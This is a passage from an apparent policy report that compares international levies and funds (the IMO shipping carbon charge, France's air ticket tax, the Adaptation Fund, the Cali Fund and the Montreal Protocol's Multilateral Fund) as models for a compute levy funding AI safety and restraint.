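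The charge is part of the Net-Zero Framework, a set of amendments to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, would apply the charge to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of the industry's emissions.

### What a ship would owe

The bill depends on a ship's fuel intensity, which is the amount of greenhouse gas released per unit of energy, including the gas released in producing the fuel. The current average is 93.3 grams per megajoule. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Q&A*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, gives the two targets that governments approved and the price of missing each:

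| Target | Cut in fuel intensity, 2028 | Cut in fuel intensity, 2035 | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (easier) | 4% | 30% | $380 for emissions above this limit |
| Direct compliance (harder) | 17% | 43% | $100 for emissions between the two limits |

A ship that burns average fuel and emits 40,000 tonnes in 2028 would owe about $1.13 million, an average of $28 a tonne. The top 4% of its emissions, or 1,600 tonnes, exceed the base limit and would cost $608,000. The next 13%, or 5,200 tonnes, fall between the two limits and would cost $520,000. The owner would pay nothing for the remaining 83%. If the fuel and the prices stayed the same, the bill would rise to about $5.1 million in 2035.

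Conventional fuel cost $22.78 per gigajoule in Singapore in October 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). At that price, a year's fuel for the ship would cost about $9.8 million, and the 2028 charge would add about 12%.

Fuel prices also show why there are two rates. Sustainable methanol cost $48.47 per gigajoule. If it only just met the IMO's definition of a near-zero fuel (19 grams per megajoule), switching to it would cost about $346 per tonne of emissions avoided, a little less than the $380 rate and far more than the $100 rate. An owner whose engines can burn methanol would therefore use enough to reach the base target, about 5% of the ship's energy, and pay $100 a tonne for the rest.

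A ship that beats the harder target earns surplus units, which its owner can save or sell to the owners of ships that miss the base target. If the owner in the example bought 1,600 of these units at $300 each, the bill would fall by $128,000. But the $480,000 paid for the units would go to the owner of the cleaner ship, and the IMO's fund would lose $608,000.

Gabbatiss reported that researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the fund to receive $11–12 billion a year in its first three years. The money would reward ships that use near-zero fuels, help developing countries with infrastructure and training, and compensate vulnerable states for harm from the new rules. UCL estimated that the fuel rewards alone could cost $12–24 billion by the early 2030s. UCL (2025) said the expected revenue would not cover both the rewards and support for developing countries. A compute levy that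 paid for both research and restraint could also raise too little for both.

### From a flat levy to a failed adoption

Before the April 2025 meeting, more than 60 countries supported a flat levy on every tonne of emissions, but they disagreed widely about the rate. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the shipowners' main trade body, suggested starting at $20, the European Union proposed $100, and the Pacific islands wanted at least $150. At those rates, the ship in the example would have paid $800,000, $4 million or $6 million. Its first-year bill under the framework is much closer to the shipowners' figure than to the islands'.

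China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa opposed a flat levy and preferred a system in which ships that missed a fuel standard would buy credits. Singapore proposed a compromise with two targets, and most of the levy's supporters accepted it. A Swiss trade association thought the supporters probably had enough votes to win without compromising, but the supporters wanted broader agreement.

The United States left the talks partway through the week and called carbon pricing "blatantly unfair". Saudi Arabia then asked for a vote, and the framework passed 63 to 16, with 25 abstentions. Riviera Maritime Media listed China, India, Brazil, Japan and the EU among the supporters, and Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela among the opponents. The Pacific islands abstained because they wanted a stronger measure.

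Approval needed only a simple majority. Adoption, the next step, needs two-thirds of the votes cast by parties to the relevant part of the treaty, not counting abstentions. There are 108 such parties, so if all of them voted, 37 could block it. Governments don't have to ratify the change. It takes effect 16 months after adoption unless at least a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage, object within the first ten months. If it takes effect, it binds every party except those that objected.

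Governments met in October 2025 to adopt the framework. By then the Trump administration had threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported it. Delegates from many developing countries called the pressure "bullying", according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world’s first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. The United States and Saudi Arabia also proposed changing the procedure to require explicit acceptance of the new rules, which would have added hurdles for many developing countries.

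The adoption vote never took place. Saudi Arabia called for a vote on adjourning the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, Lloyd's List reported. EU countries generally voted against the delay, but Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained. Opponents needed only a simple majority to postpone the charge, and they avoided the question of whether it was a good idea.

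It is hard to say how many votes the American threats changed. China supported the framework in April and the delay in October, and in December 2026 Carbon Brief still listed China as a backer of the framework. Some governments may have supported the delay because they wanted more time rather than no charge.

### Cost, consent and the word "tax"

The United States asked the IMO in March 2026 to stop considering the framework altogether. It argued that the rules would promote "expensive and unavailable fuels" and make existing fleets less reliable, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). It also said compulsory payments would raise transport costs and consumer prices.

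The complaint about fuel has some basis. Sustainable methanol costs more than twice as much as conventional fuel, and low-carbon fuels make up less than 1% of what ships burn, against an IMO target of at least 5% by 2030. However, shipowners don't have to buy methanol, because they can also comply by paying the charge. Most consumers would notice little change in prices, since fuel is only part of the cost of a voyage and the voyage is a small part of the price of most goods. The effect would be larger for cheap, bulky cargo such as grain, which is why some developing countries worry about exports and food prices.

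The UN's trade agency, UNCTAD, studied the options under discussion for the IMO and found that all of them would raise shipping costs and reduce global output somewhat. Output fell least when a fuel standard was combined with a levy of $150–300 a tonne and money was sent to the poorest countries and small islands. Brazil dismissed the results as "nonsensical", and Saudi Arabia thought the study gave too much weight to levies. UNCTAD left out the benefits of limiting climate change, so its figures overstate the net cost of every option.

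Oil producers, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, also argue that a framework with so many opponents lacks the consensus it would need to work. The IMO usually decides by consensus, but its members agreed to a treaty that allows a two-thirds vote, and requiring unanimity would let any one member block the others.

Consent is a harder question for a state that votes against the framework. According to the Norwegian law firm Thommessen, the framework would cover any ship in a participating state's waters, whatever its flag. An American ship sailing to Rotterdam would therefore have to comply even if the United States had formally objected. Supporters consider this essential because owners could otherwise avoid the charge by registering their ships in a country that stayed out.

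The IMO denies that the charge is a "global carbon tax". It points out that ships pay only above certain emissions limits, that clean ships can earn money, and that the revenue goes into a dedicated fund rather than national treasuries. The first two points distinguish it from a flat tax. The third is unlikely to reassure a government that objects to international bodies having their own income. The fund has remained a main target of opposition even after negotiators proposed renaming it, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026).

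Supporters argue that one worldwide rule would treat all ships alike, while the alternative is a patchwork of national and regional charges. The EU already has its own fuel rules. This argument appeals to many shipowners. ICS's *Support for adoption of IMO Net Zero Framework* (2025) urged governments to adopt the framework as it stood, with more attention to rewards. *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay* (Schuler, 2026) reports that by late 2026, 107 shipping organisations still wanted a global rule but were asking for a "pragmatic" alternative to the framework that drew on several proposals.

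Poorer states also have a direct interest in the fund. Cleaner fuel will raise their transport costs with or without a charge, and Jesse Fahnestock of the Global Maritime Forum, a nonprofit, argued in 2025 that only a levy could raise the money to offset the increase. The framework was already a concession for small islands threatened by rising seas.

### The plans from Japan and China

The framework survived the IMO's meeting in April and May 2026, but governments agreed to consider amendments. The US State Department claimed this as a success because the talks could now cover plans without carbon pricing, according to Biofuels Digest's *IMO Net-Zero Framework survives MEPC 84* (2026). Other delegations disputed that interpretation.

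Japan voted for the framework in 2025, but in September 2026 it proposed replacing the pricing system with contributions that shipowners would direct themselves. Observers told The Maritime Executive that other countries "robustly rejected" this, and that at least two-thirds of states seemed to support central pricing and collection. Two months later, UCL noticed growing support for letting owners pay for projects directly, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), though most of the states that spoke still wanted two targets, a central fund and cash rewards for clean fuel.

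Japan's idea is appealing because no international body would have to handle the money. Nobody has experience running a worldwide carbon price, and Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026) reports that the head of Lloyd's Register, a ship-classification company, said much of the concern was about this. But shipowners who choose the project can choose one they would have paid for anyway.

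China's proposal was a smaller change. It kept payments to ships that use cleaner fuels as a central feature and might combine the charge and the payment in a single transaction. The Maritime Executive reported broad support for it in September, and by December China and Norway were both proposing extra incentives for clean fuel. Larger payments could speed up the switch to cleaner fuels, but they would leave less money for poorer countries unless the charge also rose.

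Several delegations also raised a legal objection in November, arguing that MARPOL's rules on air pollution don't allow compulsory contributions, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). If that argument prevailed, supporters would need a different treaty and would probably lose the procedure that lets them avoid seeking every parliament's approval.

### What governments approved in December 2026

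Governments had set aside 4 December 2026 for a possible adoption vote, but cancelled the session and used the day to continue their regular meeting. At the end of that meeting they did not adopt a charge, but approved an outline from the chair of the climate talks as the likely basis for further negotiation, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

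| | Framework of April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Two, with figures to 2035 | One at first, splitting into two later, with no figures or date for the split |
| Price per tonne | $380 and $100 | Not settled |
| Alternatives to cleaner fuel | Buy surplus units or pay the fund | Investment in projects becomes another option |
| Use of the revenue | Clean-fuel rewards and help for poorer states | Decision on the division postponed |
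| Entry into force | 2027, with targets from 2028 | 2029 at the earliest, with targets from 2030 |

A ship over the limit would still have to pay or invest, but the amount is open again. Because there would be only one target at first, it is unclear whether the two prices would apply. In *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, Schuler (2026) described key elements of the pricing as unresolved. The money could still go to the fund, but no one can estimate the fund's income without knowing the targets, the price and how many owners would invest instead of paying.

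A group of oil producers including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed that investment option. It would allow "investments with returns", so an owner could profit from missing a target. If the ship in the example put its $608,000 into a fuel depot that earned 8% a year, the owner would receive about $49,000 annually and still own the stake. A delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work" and expected most of the money to go to commercially attractive projects, with small islands benefiting last. The EU, Britain, Kenya and Pacific countries also criticised the idea, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026).

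The next talks are due in April 2027. Carbon Brief says adoption is possible after that, but the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, says governments must circulate substantive changes for six months before adopting them. If they agreed on the wording in April, they could adopt it in about October 2027, and it would take effect around February 2029. Governments could technically still adopt the original framework, perhaps more quickly because they have already circulated it, but Schuler considers its adoption increasingly unlikely.

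Even this timetable depends on the next meeting succeeding. Tonga warned that governments were only delaying the main arguments and might be unable to resolve them. Tuvalu's foreign minister said that the islands were willing to take their case elsewhere, such as to the International Court of Justice.

### Whether a compute levy could survive American opposition

The United States is not among the largest powers in international shipping, and its walkout in April 2025 did not stop the vote. Its influence came later, from its ability to punish other countries through trade. It would have more power over a compute levy, because many of the leading AI developers and their data centres are American. A levy without the United States would miss much of the revenue, and Washington could still threaten tariffs against the countries that joined.

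The US government opposes compulsory charges on shipping under an international agreement, but it doesn't object to charging for compute as such. It already takes a share of some chip sales to China, and in November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. It might therefore find it easier to accept a levy that each country collected from its own companies and kept.

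Collecting the levy nationally would work better for funding research than for paying states to hold back, because each government could leave those payments to the others. Payments for restraint probably need a common fund or binding national shares, and that part of the shipping plan has drawn some of the fiercest opposition.

Other countries could charge for American AI services through something like the token tax, much as the shipping rules would apply to American ships in foreign waters. But inspectors can board a ship in port, whereas a developer can serve foreign customers from Texas and might withdraw the service instead of paying. Irwin and colleagues expect a coalition with a market as large as the EU's to withstand American retaliation. However, the shipping coalition included the EU and still could not hold a majority against a one-year delay.

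Concessions won over some opponents of the shipping levy. China and Brazil had resisted a flat levy but voted for the compromise, so their objections were at least partly about the levy's design. The United States and Saudi Arabia still opposed the compromise. Cutting a compute levy from 1% to 0.5% might similarly win over a government worried about costs, but it would do little to satisfy one that rejects international charges altogether.

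A safety levy may meet less resistance than the shipping charge, which would add about 12% to a typical fuel bill in its first year and threatens oil exporters' sales. A 1% charge on chips would be far smaller and wouldn't aim to reduce their use. But the shipping plan could build on an existing treaty with a quick amendment procedure, while a compute levy would probably need a new treaty that every member had to ratify.

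If negotiators for a compute levy offered companies an investment option to win support, the option would have the same weaknesses as a tax credit for safety research, and the shared fund would also lose the money.

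## Air ticket, carbon credit and genetic data levies

The shipping charge stalled because it needed votes from governments that opposed it. Three other schemes raise money for shared purposes without asking every country to accept a tax. France and a few other countries tax air passengers under their own laws and have given part of the money to Unitaid, which pays for medicines and other health products in poorer countries. The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, takes a share of carbon credits. The Cali Fund asks companies that use genetic data to contribute but can't make them pay.

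### France's tax on air tickets

When the French levy began in July 2006, passengers paid €1–10 for a European flight and €4–40 for a long one, depending on ticket class, according to Leading Group's *Information sheet on the airline-ticket levy* (2023). The civil aviation authority collected the money and transferred it to a solidarity fund at the French development agency. The fund supported Unitaid and other health programmes.

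A ticket levy needs no treaty because each government chooses its own rate and decides which passengers pay. It is also cheap to start because airports already collect taxes. Brookings (2016) adds that a developing country could pass much of the burden to foreigners by taxing only international first-class and business-class passengers.

Ten countries have contributed to Unitaid through an air levy at some point: France, Chile, South Korea and seven in Africa. Brazil, Norway and Britain helped found the organisation but aren't among them. Unitaid says more than two-thirds of its budget since 2006 has come from solidarity levies.

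Much of the revenue from the French levy never went to global health. The levy raised €436 million in 2023, but the solidarity fund's share was capped at €210 million, according to a budget amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Of the €2.63 an economy passenger paid for a European flight, at most €1.27 went to the fund, which supported other programmes as well as Unitaid. Once revenue had passed the cap, extra passengers added nothing to the fund.

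In March 2025 France raised the rates sharply. Bellay, Califer and colleagues (2026), in *Rapport d'information sur l'impact des taxes et redevances*, a report for the French parliament, give the old and new amounts per passenger:

| Flight from France | Economy, before | Economy, after | Business or first, before | Business or first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within Europe | €2.63 | €7.40 | €20.27 | €30 |
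| Elsewhere, up to 5,500 km | €7.51 | €15 | €63.07 | €80 |
| Elsewhere, over 5,500 km | €7.51 | €40 | €63.07 | €120 |

Passengers on private jets now pay between €210 and €2,100. The levy should bring in about €1.3 billion a year, roughly three times as much as in 2023, but none of it is reserved for development. The 2025 budget law abolished the solidarity fund. About 20% of the revenue now goes to transport infrastructure and the rest to the general budget, according to the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Premiers retours sur la hausse de TSBA de mars 2025* (2025).

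France can still pay Unitaid out of its aid budget, but it has to allocate the money each year. In June 2024, Unitaid (2024) had praised the French arrangement as a "predictable and robust" source of revenue. *Amendement n° I-1539 (Rect)*, by Gouffier Valente, Berville and colleagues (2025), would have reserved €738 million of the levy for the development agency, but it lapsed.

The American oil tax stopped raising money when Congress let it expire. The French air ticket tax survived and grew, but the cause it was meant to fund lost its share of the revenue. A compute levy would face the same risk, especially if AI spending kept rising and the levy raised far more than safety researchers could use, because a finance ministry short of money would be tempted to take the surplus.

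### The coalition to tax premium flights

France, Kenya and Barbados launched a coalition with Spain, Benin, Sierra Leone, Somalia, and Antigua and Barbuda in mid-2025 to spread ticket levies to more countries. A French minister told GreenAir News that the French proposal would have members charge business-class and first-class passengers, raise existing levies towards a common level and tax private jets. The coalition had nine members by the end of the year, according to the aviation industry group ATAG (2025).

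A country can join the coalition without taxing air tickets. Spain joined in Seville, but that November the French ministry still listed it as having no ticket tax. The coalition can't force members to pass a law, so its size is a poor guide to how much money it will raise.

The task force behind the coalition proposes a levy of $175–250 on premium tickets. IATA, the airlines' trade association, objects that the predicted yield of over $90 billion a year is about three times the industry's estimated profit for 2024, as reported in Travel News' *IATA slams premium flyer tax*. Nine countries could not raise nearly that much. In comparing the yield with profit, IATA also assumes that airlines would bear the cost, but the French ministry found that they passed most or all of the 2025 increase on to passengers.

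To show that passengers would tolerate the charge, the task force studied what happened when fuel prices jumped in 2026. According to Boursorama's *Climat : vers une taxation renforcée des vols premium*, premium fares were about 8.7% higher from March to July than a year earlier, yet premium bookings rose about 5%, while economy bookings fell 3%. This is useful evidence, although the task force is campaigning for the levy and other causes may have lifted demand. Some travellers could also avoid a levy in nine countries by starting from another country, which they couldn't do to escape the higher fares in 2026 because fuel became more expensive everywhere.

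At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, seven governments including Britain, Kenya and Spain called for wider use of small levies on polluting industries. Heath (2026), in *COP31 coalition pressing for new levies and taxes on fossil fuels*, reports an estimate that such levies could raise $129 billion a year by 2035. She also notes that development aid fell 23% in 2025, the largest drop on record. Tight budgets make a new source of aid more valuable, but they also give governments a reason to keep the proceeds, as France did.

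### The Adaptation Fund's share of carbon credits

The Adaptation Fund's original income came from a carbon market created by the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A wind farm or other clean project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of emissions it avoided, and could sell the credits to companies and governments in richer countries that had to meet emissions targets. The UN body that issued the credits kept 2% of them for the fund to sell, except from projects in the poorest countries.

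This charge was deducted from the credits a project earned, so nobody had to invoice for it. If a project earned 100,000 credits, its owner received 98,000 and the fund received 2,000. Owners who wanted credits couldn't refuse the charge, and no national parliament voted on the money each year.

The levy's weakness was that its income depended on the price of credits. European companies were the main buyers, and the recession after 2008 reduced their need for credits while new projects kept supplying more. The European Union also stopped accepting most credits from new projects after 2012. Credits that had sold for more than $20 in 2008 were worth less than $1 by the end of 2012. The fund's 2,000 credits would have brought in $40,000 at $20 each, but only $1,000 at 50 cents. Low prices also discouraged new projects, so there were fewer credits to take a share of.

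Credit sales have earned the fund only about $200 million. It had received about $2 billion in total by late 2025, according to RECYCLING magazin's *Deutschland stellt 60 Millionen Euro für globalen Anpassungsfonds bereit* (2025). Donations therefore make up roughly nine-tenths of its income, and Germany alone has given about €610 million.

Donations to the Adaptation Fund have been unstable too. At the 2021 climate summit, donors had pledged more than $232 million with several days of talks left, according to FBC News' *$232 million pledged for Climate Adaptation Fund* (2021). In 2025 they pledged about $135 million against a target of $300 million, missing it for the third year in a row, according to Down To Earth's *Global Adaptation Fund Board got less than half of minimally required funding* (2025). In November 2026 they pledged $50.2 million, one-sixth of the fund's annual goal of at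 least $300 million.

A few governments account for most of the decline. The United States pledged $50 million in 2021, almost as much as all donors together pledged in 2026. In 2026 it pledged nothing, and neither did Britain, Canada, France, Italy or Australia, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*. Germany's pledge fell from about $70 million in 2025 to $11.1 million. The fund accepts money all year, so the final total for 2026 may be higher. But the projects countries are preparing for it would cost nearly $2.4 billion, about 48 times what donors pledged in November.

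The fund's chair wants to return to carbon credits. In The Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026), he urges governments to move the fund fully under the Paris Agreement, whose newer carbon market would give it 5% of credits instead of 2%. The larger share would raise more money while prices were good, but it couldn't make up for another crash. At 50 cents a credit, 5% of the same project's credits would be worth $2,500, far below the original $40,000.

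A levy on computing might work better if it were collected in kind. Requiring cloud companies to hand over 2% of their chip-hours would let researchers run the same experiments even if the rental price halved. The fund would lose money only on the hours it sold to pay salaries or to compensate a state for holding back.

### The Cali Fund's request to companies

The Cali Fund collects money from companies that profit from "digital sequence information", the genetic code of plants, animals and microbes stored in online databases. A drug company can search these databases for a useful enzyme without visiting the country where the organism lives or asking that country's permission. Governments agreed in 2024 that such companies should help pay to protect nature, and that half of the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

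The suggested contribution is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. According to Hindustan Times' *Cali COP16 takeaways*, it applies to companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue.

The company can also pay nothing. By 10 November 2026, the fund had received $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). Its designers had hoped for about $1 billion a year. Researchers at the London School of Economics identified 21,690 potential contributors, which could pay about $3.65 billion a year at the suggested rates, or $929 million on more cautious assumptions. The 15 largest drug companies, none of which has paid,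 would have owed about $756 million, less than 0.5% of their 2025 profits, according to an analysis relayed in Mediafax's *Un fond mondial trebuia să strângă un miliard de dolari* (2026).

Free riding explains much of this. In The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI says a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. A company that paid $10 million would get the same free data as a rival that paid nothing.

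The drug industry also objects that some medicines don't depend on digital genetic data, so a charge on a company's total revenue could be out of proportion to its use of the data. Companies fear paying twice, once to the fund and again under national laws on genetic resources. Both complaints are reasonable, but charging for actual use would be very hard because the main databases record 34 million downloads a year and only 16% of sequences include the country of origin.

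The head of the UN biodiversity convention, Astrid Schomaker, called the fund's income "obviously disappointing" but said that companies need time to trust a new instrument, according to El Espectador's *COP17*. Governments met in Armenia in October 2026, failed to settle the fund's rules and postponed the decisions until 2028. Any government could require companies in its territory to pay, much as France taxes air passengers, but campaigners know of no country that is considering a law to encourage contributions.

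The list of businesses expected to pay already includes AI services that use genetic data, according to Sakshi Post's *Now, companies to use data from genetic resources to contribute*. One of the five contributors, the British firm TierraViva AI, gave $1,000.

The AI companies' own safety fund has raised much more, a little over $10 million. It started with four large developers, who would notice if one of them didn't pay, whereas nobody would notice one missing contributor among thousands. A voluntary AI levy might therefore work within a small group of developers, but it would still raise far less than a compulsory 1% levy on chip sales.

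### Why computing is easier to move than passengers

The three schemes differ in how firmly they bind the payer and how easily the payer can escape:

| | Who has to pay | What makes the income change | How to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air ticket levy | Passengers, under national law | Traffic, rates and budget laws | Depart from another country |
| Share of carbon credits | Projects that want UN credits | Number and price of credits | Sell through another carbon market |
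| Cali Fund | Nobody | Companies' goodwill | Ignore the request |

Most air passengers can't easily depart from another country, because they start from where they live. An economy passenger flying from Paris to Tokyo pays €40 under the French levy. Belgium's ticket tax is €5, so leaving from Brussels would save €35, but the train there could easily cost that much and would add hours to the journey.

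While France's rates were low, the levy had no visible effect on air travel. DG Trésor, the French treasury directorate, reports that the number of air passengers rose 42% between 2010 and 2024. A 2011 parliamentary report found no harm to traffic or airline jobs, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Air ticket tax in France helps fight HIV/AIDS, TB and malaria*. Traffic might still have grown faster without the levy.

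The higher rates of 2025 probably had an effect. From the second quarter of that year, airlines increased the number of seats from France by 1.5%, compared with 4.5% in the rest of Europe, and easyJet and Ryanair cut back their French flights. The ministry that published these figures says it can't separate the effect of the tax from other causes, such as France's weaker economy. Some of the shortfall may come from airlines' decisions, since they can move aircraft to another country far more easily than passengers can move house.

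Computing work is more like the aircraft than the passenger because it can move to avoid a levy. A developer can run a training job at a data centre in another country without relocating its staff. Suppose the job costs $100 million and a 1% levy adds $1 million. If moving the job costs $200,000 in data transfers and engineers' time, the developer saves $800,000 by moving it.

Some computing is harder to move. A hospital may have to keep patient records in its own country, and export controls limit where the best chips can go. A data centre can't move once it is built, although its owner can build the next one elsewhere. A shortage of chips abroad would also keep more developers at home, at least until companies had built new data centres outside the levy's reach.

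France exempts connecting passengers and air freight from its levy. Someone flying from New York to Nairobi can change planes in Amsterdam as easily as in Paris, so a tax on connections would mostly send business to other airports. The levy still raises money because millions of passengers begin their journeys in France. But a national compute levy that exempted the work most easily moved abroad would exempt many of the large training runs that produce the most capable models.

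## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

Since 1991, the Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries to stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It compensates restraint, but it is not funded by a levy. Richer governments owe it assessed contributions, and each decides how to raise the money.

### The bargain of 1990

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. In the early 1970s scientists warned that CFCs could thin the ozone layer, which would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and richer countries had to start first. Developing countries got a grace period in which they could increase their use, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts. To qualify, a country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals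 per person each year.

China and India stayed out of the protocol at first. They used few CFCs, but together they had about two billion people and expected to build many refrigerators. At 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world production in the late 1980s. Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage and that Western companies owned the patents on the substitutes.

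The two sides settled in London in 1990. Developing countries accepted binding cuts after their grace period, and richer countries agreed to pay the extra cost through a new fund. The amended treaty states that poorer countries' ability to comply will depend on receiving the money and technology. The American government had resisted the fund until shortly before the meeting. The treaty also states that the arrangement sets no precedent for other environmental problems.

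Donors promised the Multilateral Fund $160 million for its first budget, covering 1991–1993, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined the Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The conditional $80 million explains why the Fund lists its first budget as $160 million while TEAP, the treaty's expert panel, gives $240 million.

### Contributions from governments, and an American tax

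Each donor's share is based on the scale the United Nations uses for its own dues and is capped at 22%, according to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). If donors owe $360 million over three years, a country at the cap pays $79.2 million, or $26.4 million a year. Donors can pay in cash, with promissory notes or by running approved projects themselves. Their contributions don't depend on how much of the controlled chemicals they use, so a donor that has stopped using them owes as much as before.

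The United States did tax the chemicals, separately. From 1 January 1990 manufacturers and importers owed:

tax = pounds sold × base rate × ozone-depletion factor

The factor measures how much ozone a pound of the chemical destroys compared with a pound of CFC-11, a common foaming agent. The base rate started at $1.37 a pound, so the seller of a tonne of CFC-11 owed about $3,000. CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, has a factor of 0.8, so its tax was a fifth lower. By 1995 the base rate was $5.35 a pound, or nearly $11,800 a tonne. A tax weighted this way tracks harm far more closely than any tax on the number of chips could.

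The tax also applied to imported products made with the chemicals, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, so a foreign factory couldn't undercut an American one by escaping the tax. A compute levy that charged customers for AI services run on foreign chips would work the same way, though those services would be harder for customs officers to detect than circuit boards.

Revenue from the US tax on CFCs went to the Treasury, and none of it was earmarked for the Fund. The tax was meant partly to capture the windfall CFC makers could earn by charging more once production limits had made CFCs scarce. It brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the early 1990s. Donors' contributions to the Fund for 1994–1996 came to $455 million, of which the United States owed at most a quarter, or about $38 million a year. Congress could have covered that with a small part of the tax revenue,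 but it used annual appropriations.

Earmarking would have caused trouble later, because a charge that ends the activity it taxes stops raising money to help others end it. American companies stopped making almost all CFCs at the end of 1995, which removed most of the tax base, while factories in Asia and Latin America still needed money to convert.

### What a factory could claim

The Fund pays incremental costs, the extra money a country or company spends to comply. Eligible items include new equipment, patents, training, imported substitutes and the early retirement of machinery, according to TEAP's summary.

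Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year and switches to hydrocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but catch fire easily. Foreign investors own 15% of the company.

| | Company's cost | Eligible for the Fund |
|---|---|---|
| New foaming machines, storage tanks and gas alarms | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| A longer production line, added at the same time | $200,000 | $0 |
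| Six months of higher running costs | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Deduction for foreign ownership | | –$180,000 |
| Total | $1,400,000 | $1,020,000 |

The Fund doesn't pay for the longer production line, because the company would have had to buy one whichever gas it used. It also doesn't pay the foreign owners' share of the cost. If the new gas had been cheaper than CFCs, the saving would have reduced the grant.

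The grant equals $10.20 per kilogram of CFC that the factory stops using each year. In the 1990s the Fund's committee set a ceiling of $13.76 per kilogram for household refrigerators. A factory with the same costs that used only 60 tonnes a year could have claimed at most about $826,000 and would have had to find the rest of the money.

These sums depend partly on the price of each gas, which affects running costs. The campaign group EIA (2025) complained that the Fund had reported a high average price for hydrocarbon refrigerants without making clear how it was calculated. If that average were too high, conversions to hydrocarbons would look more expensive than they are.

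The Fund also will not pay to convert or close CFC capacity installed after 25 July 1995, so that companies do not build factories in order to be paid to convert them. A fixed date is crude, but it did little harm in this case because the treaty would soon oblige countries to close any new CFC plants.

An incremental-cost grant is also the cheapest kind of side payment. In the earlier example, a state that would gain 6 by deploying an AI system would receive exactly 6 for not deploying it, leaving it indifferent. Developing countries accepted such terms partly because they also wanted the ozone layer protected and partly because staying outside the treaty was becoming expensive.

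### Seven votes each

An Executive Committee of seven richer and seven developing countries approves the spending. If they can't reach consensus, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group.

If all 14 members vote, a two-thirds majority is ten votes. Six donors and four recipients can pass a proposal, but seven donors and three recipients can't, because three is not a majority of the seven recipients. Any four members of either group can therefore block a decision, which prevents donors from imposing conditions that most recipients reject and recipients from awarding themselves money that most donors refuse.

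Governments have never used the double-majority rule. When they disagreed over seats on the treaty's compliance committee in July 2026, its executive secretary hoped to avoid what would have been the first vote under the Montreal Protocol, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The governments settled the dispute by acclamation. The rule has mattered as a threat, since each side knows it can't win a vote without some support from the other.

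The committee divides up the money, but all parties to the treaty decide the total every three years in a replenishment. Four agencies, including the World Bank, run most of the projects for a fee that TEAP puts at 9.6% on average. At one meeting in 2026, the committee approved $111.3 million worth of projects for 93 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

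### Paying China and India to close their CFC plants

Converting the factories that used CFCs was not enough while others went on making them. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end production by 2010. The agreements capped each country's output, in tonnes:

| Year | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 44,931 | 22,588 |
| 2005 | 18,750 | 11,294 |
| 2007 | 9,600 | 3,389 |
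| 2009 | 3,200 | 1,130 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 |

China received $20 million at the start and was due $13 million in each of the next ten years. That comes to about $3,300 per tonne of 1999 output, and India's deal comes to about $3,600 per tonne. Each government decided how to share the cuts among its own plants.

The treaty already required developing countries to halve their CFC use by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. Both countries had therefore already promised the cuts that the Fund paid for, but on condition that they received the money. Without it, they would have had a strong excuse to break their promise.

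Lost profit was the hardest item to price. Plant owners knew far more about their costs than the committee did and had a strong incentive to exaggerate their profits, so the committee sent consultants to audit the plants before negotiating a total.

Suppose a plant makes 5,000 tonnes a year at a profit of $600 a tonne, or $3 million a year, and could run for another eight years. Money that arrives later is worth less, so at an interest rate of 10% those eight years of profit are worth about $16 million at the time of closure. Selling the scrap brings in $1 million and paying off the workers costs $1.5 million, so fair compensation is about $16.5 million, or $3,300 per tonne of annual output. If the owner persuaded the auditors that the plant could run for 15 more years, the profit would be worth nearly $23 million.

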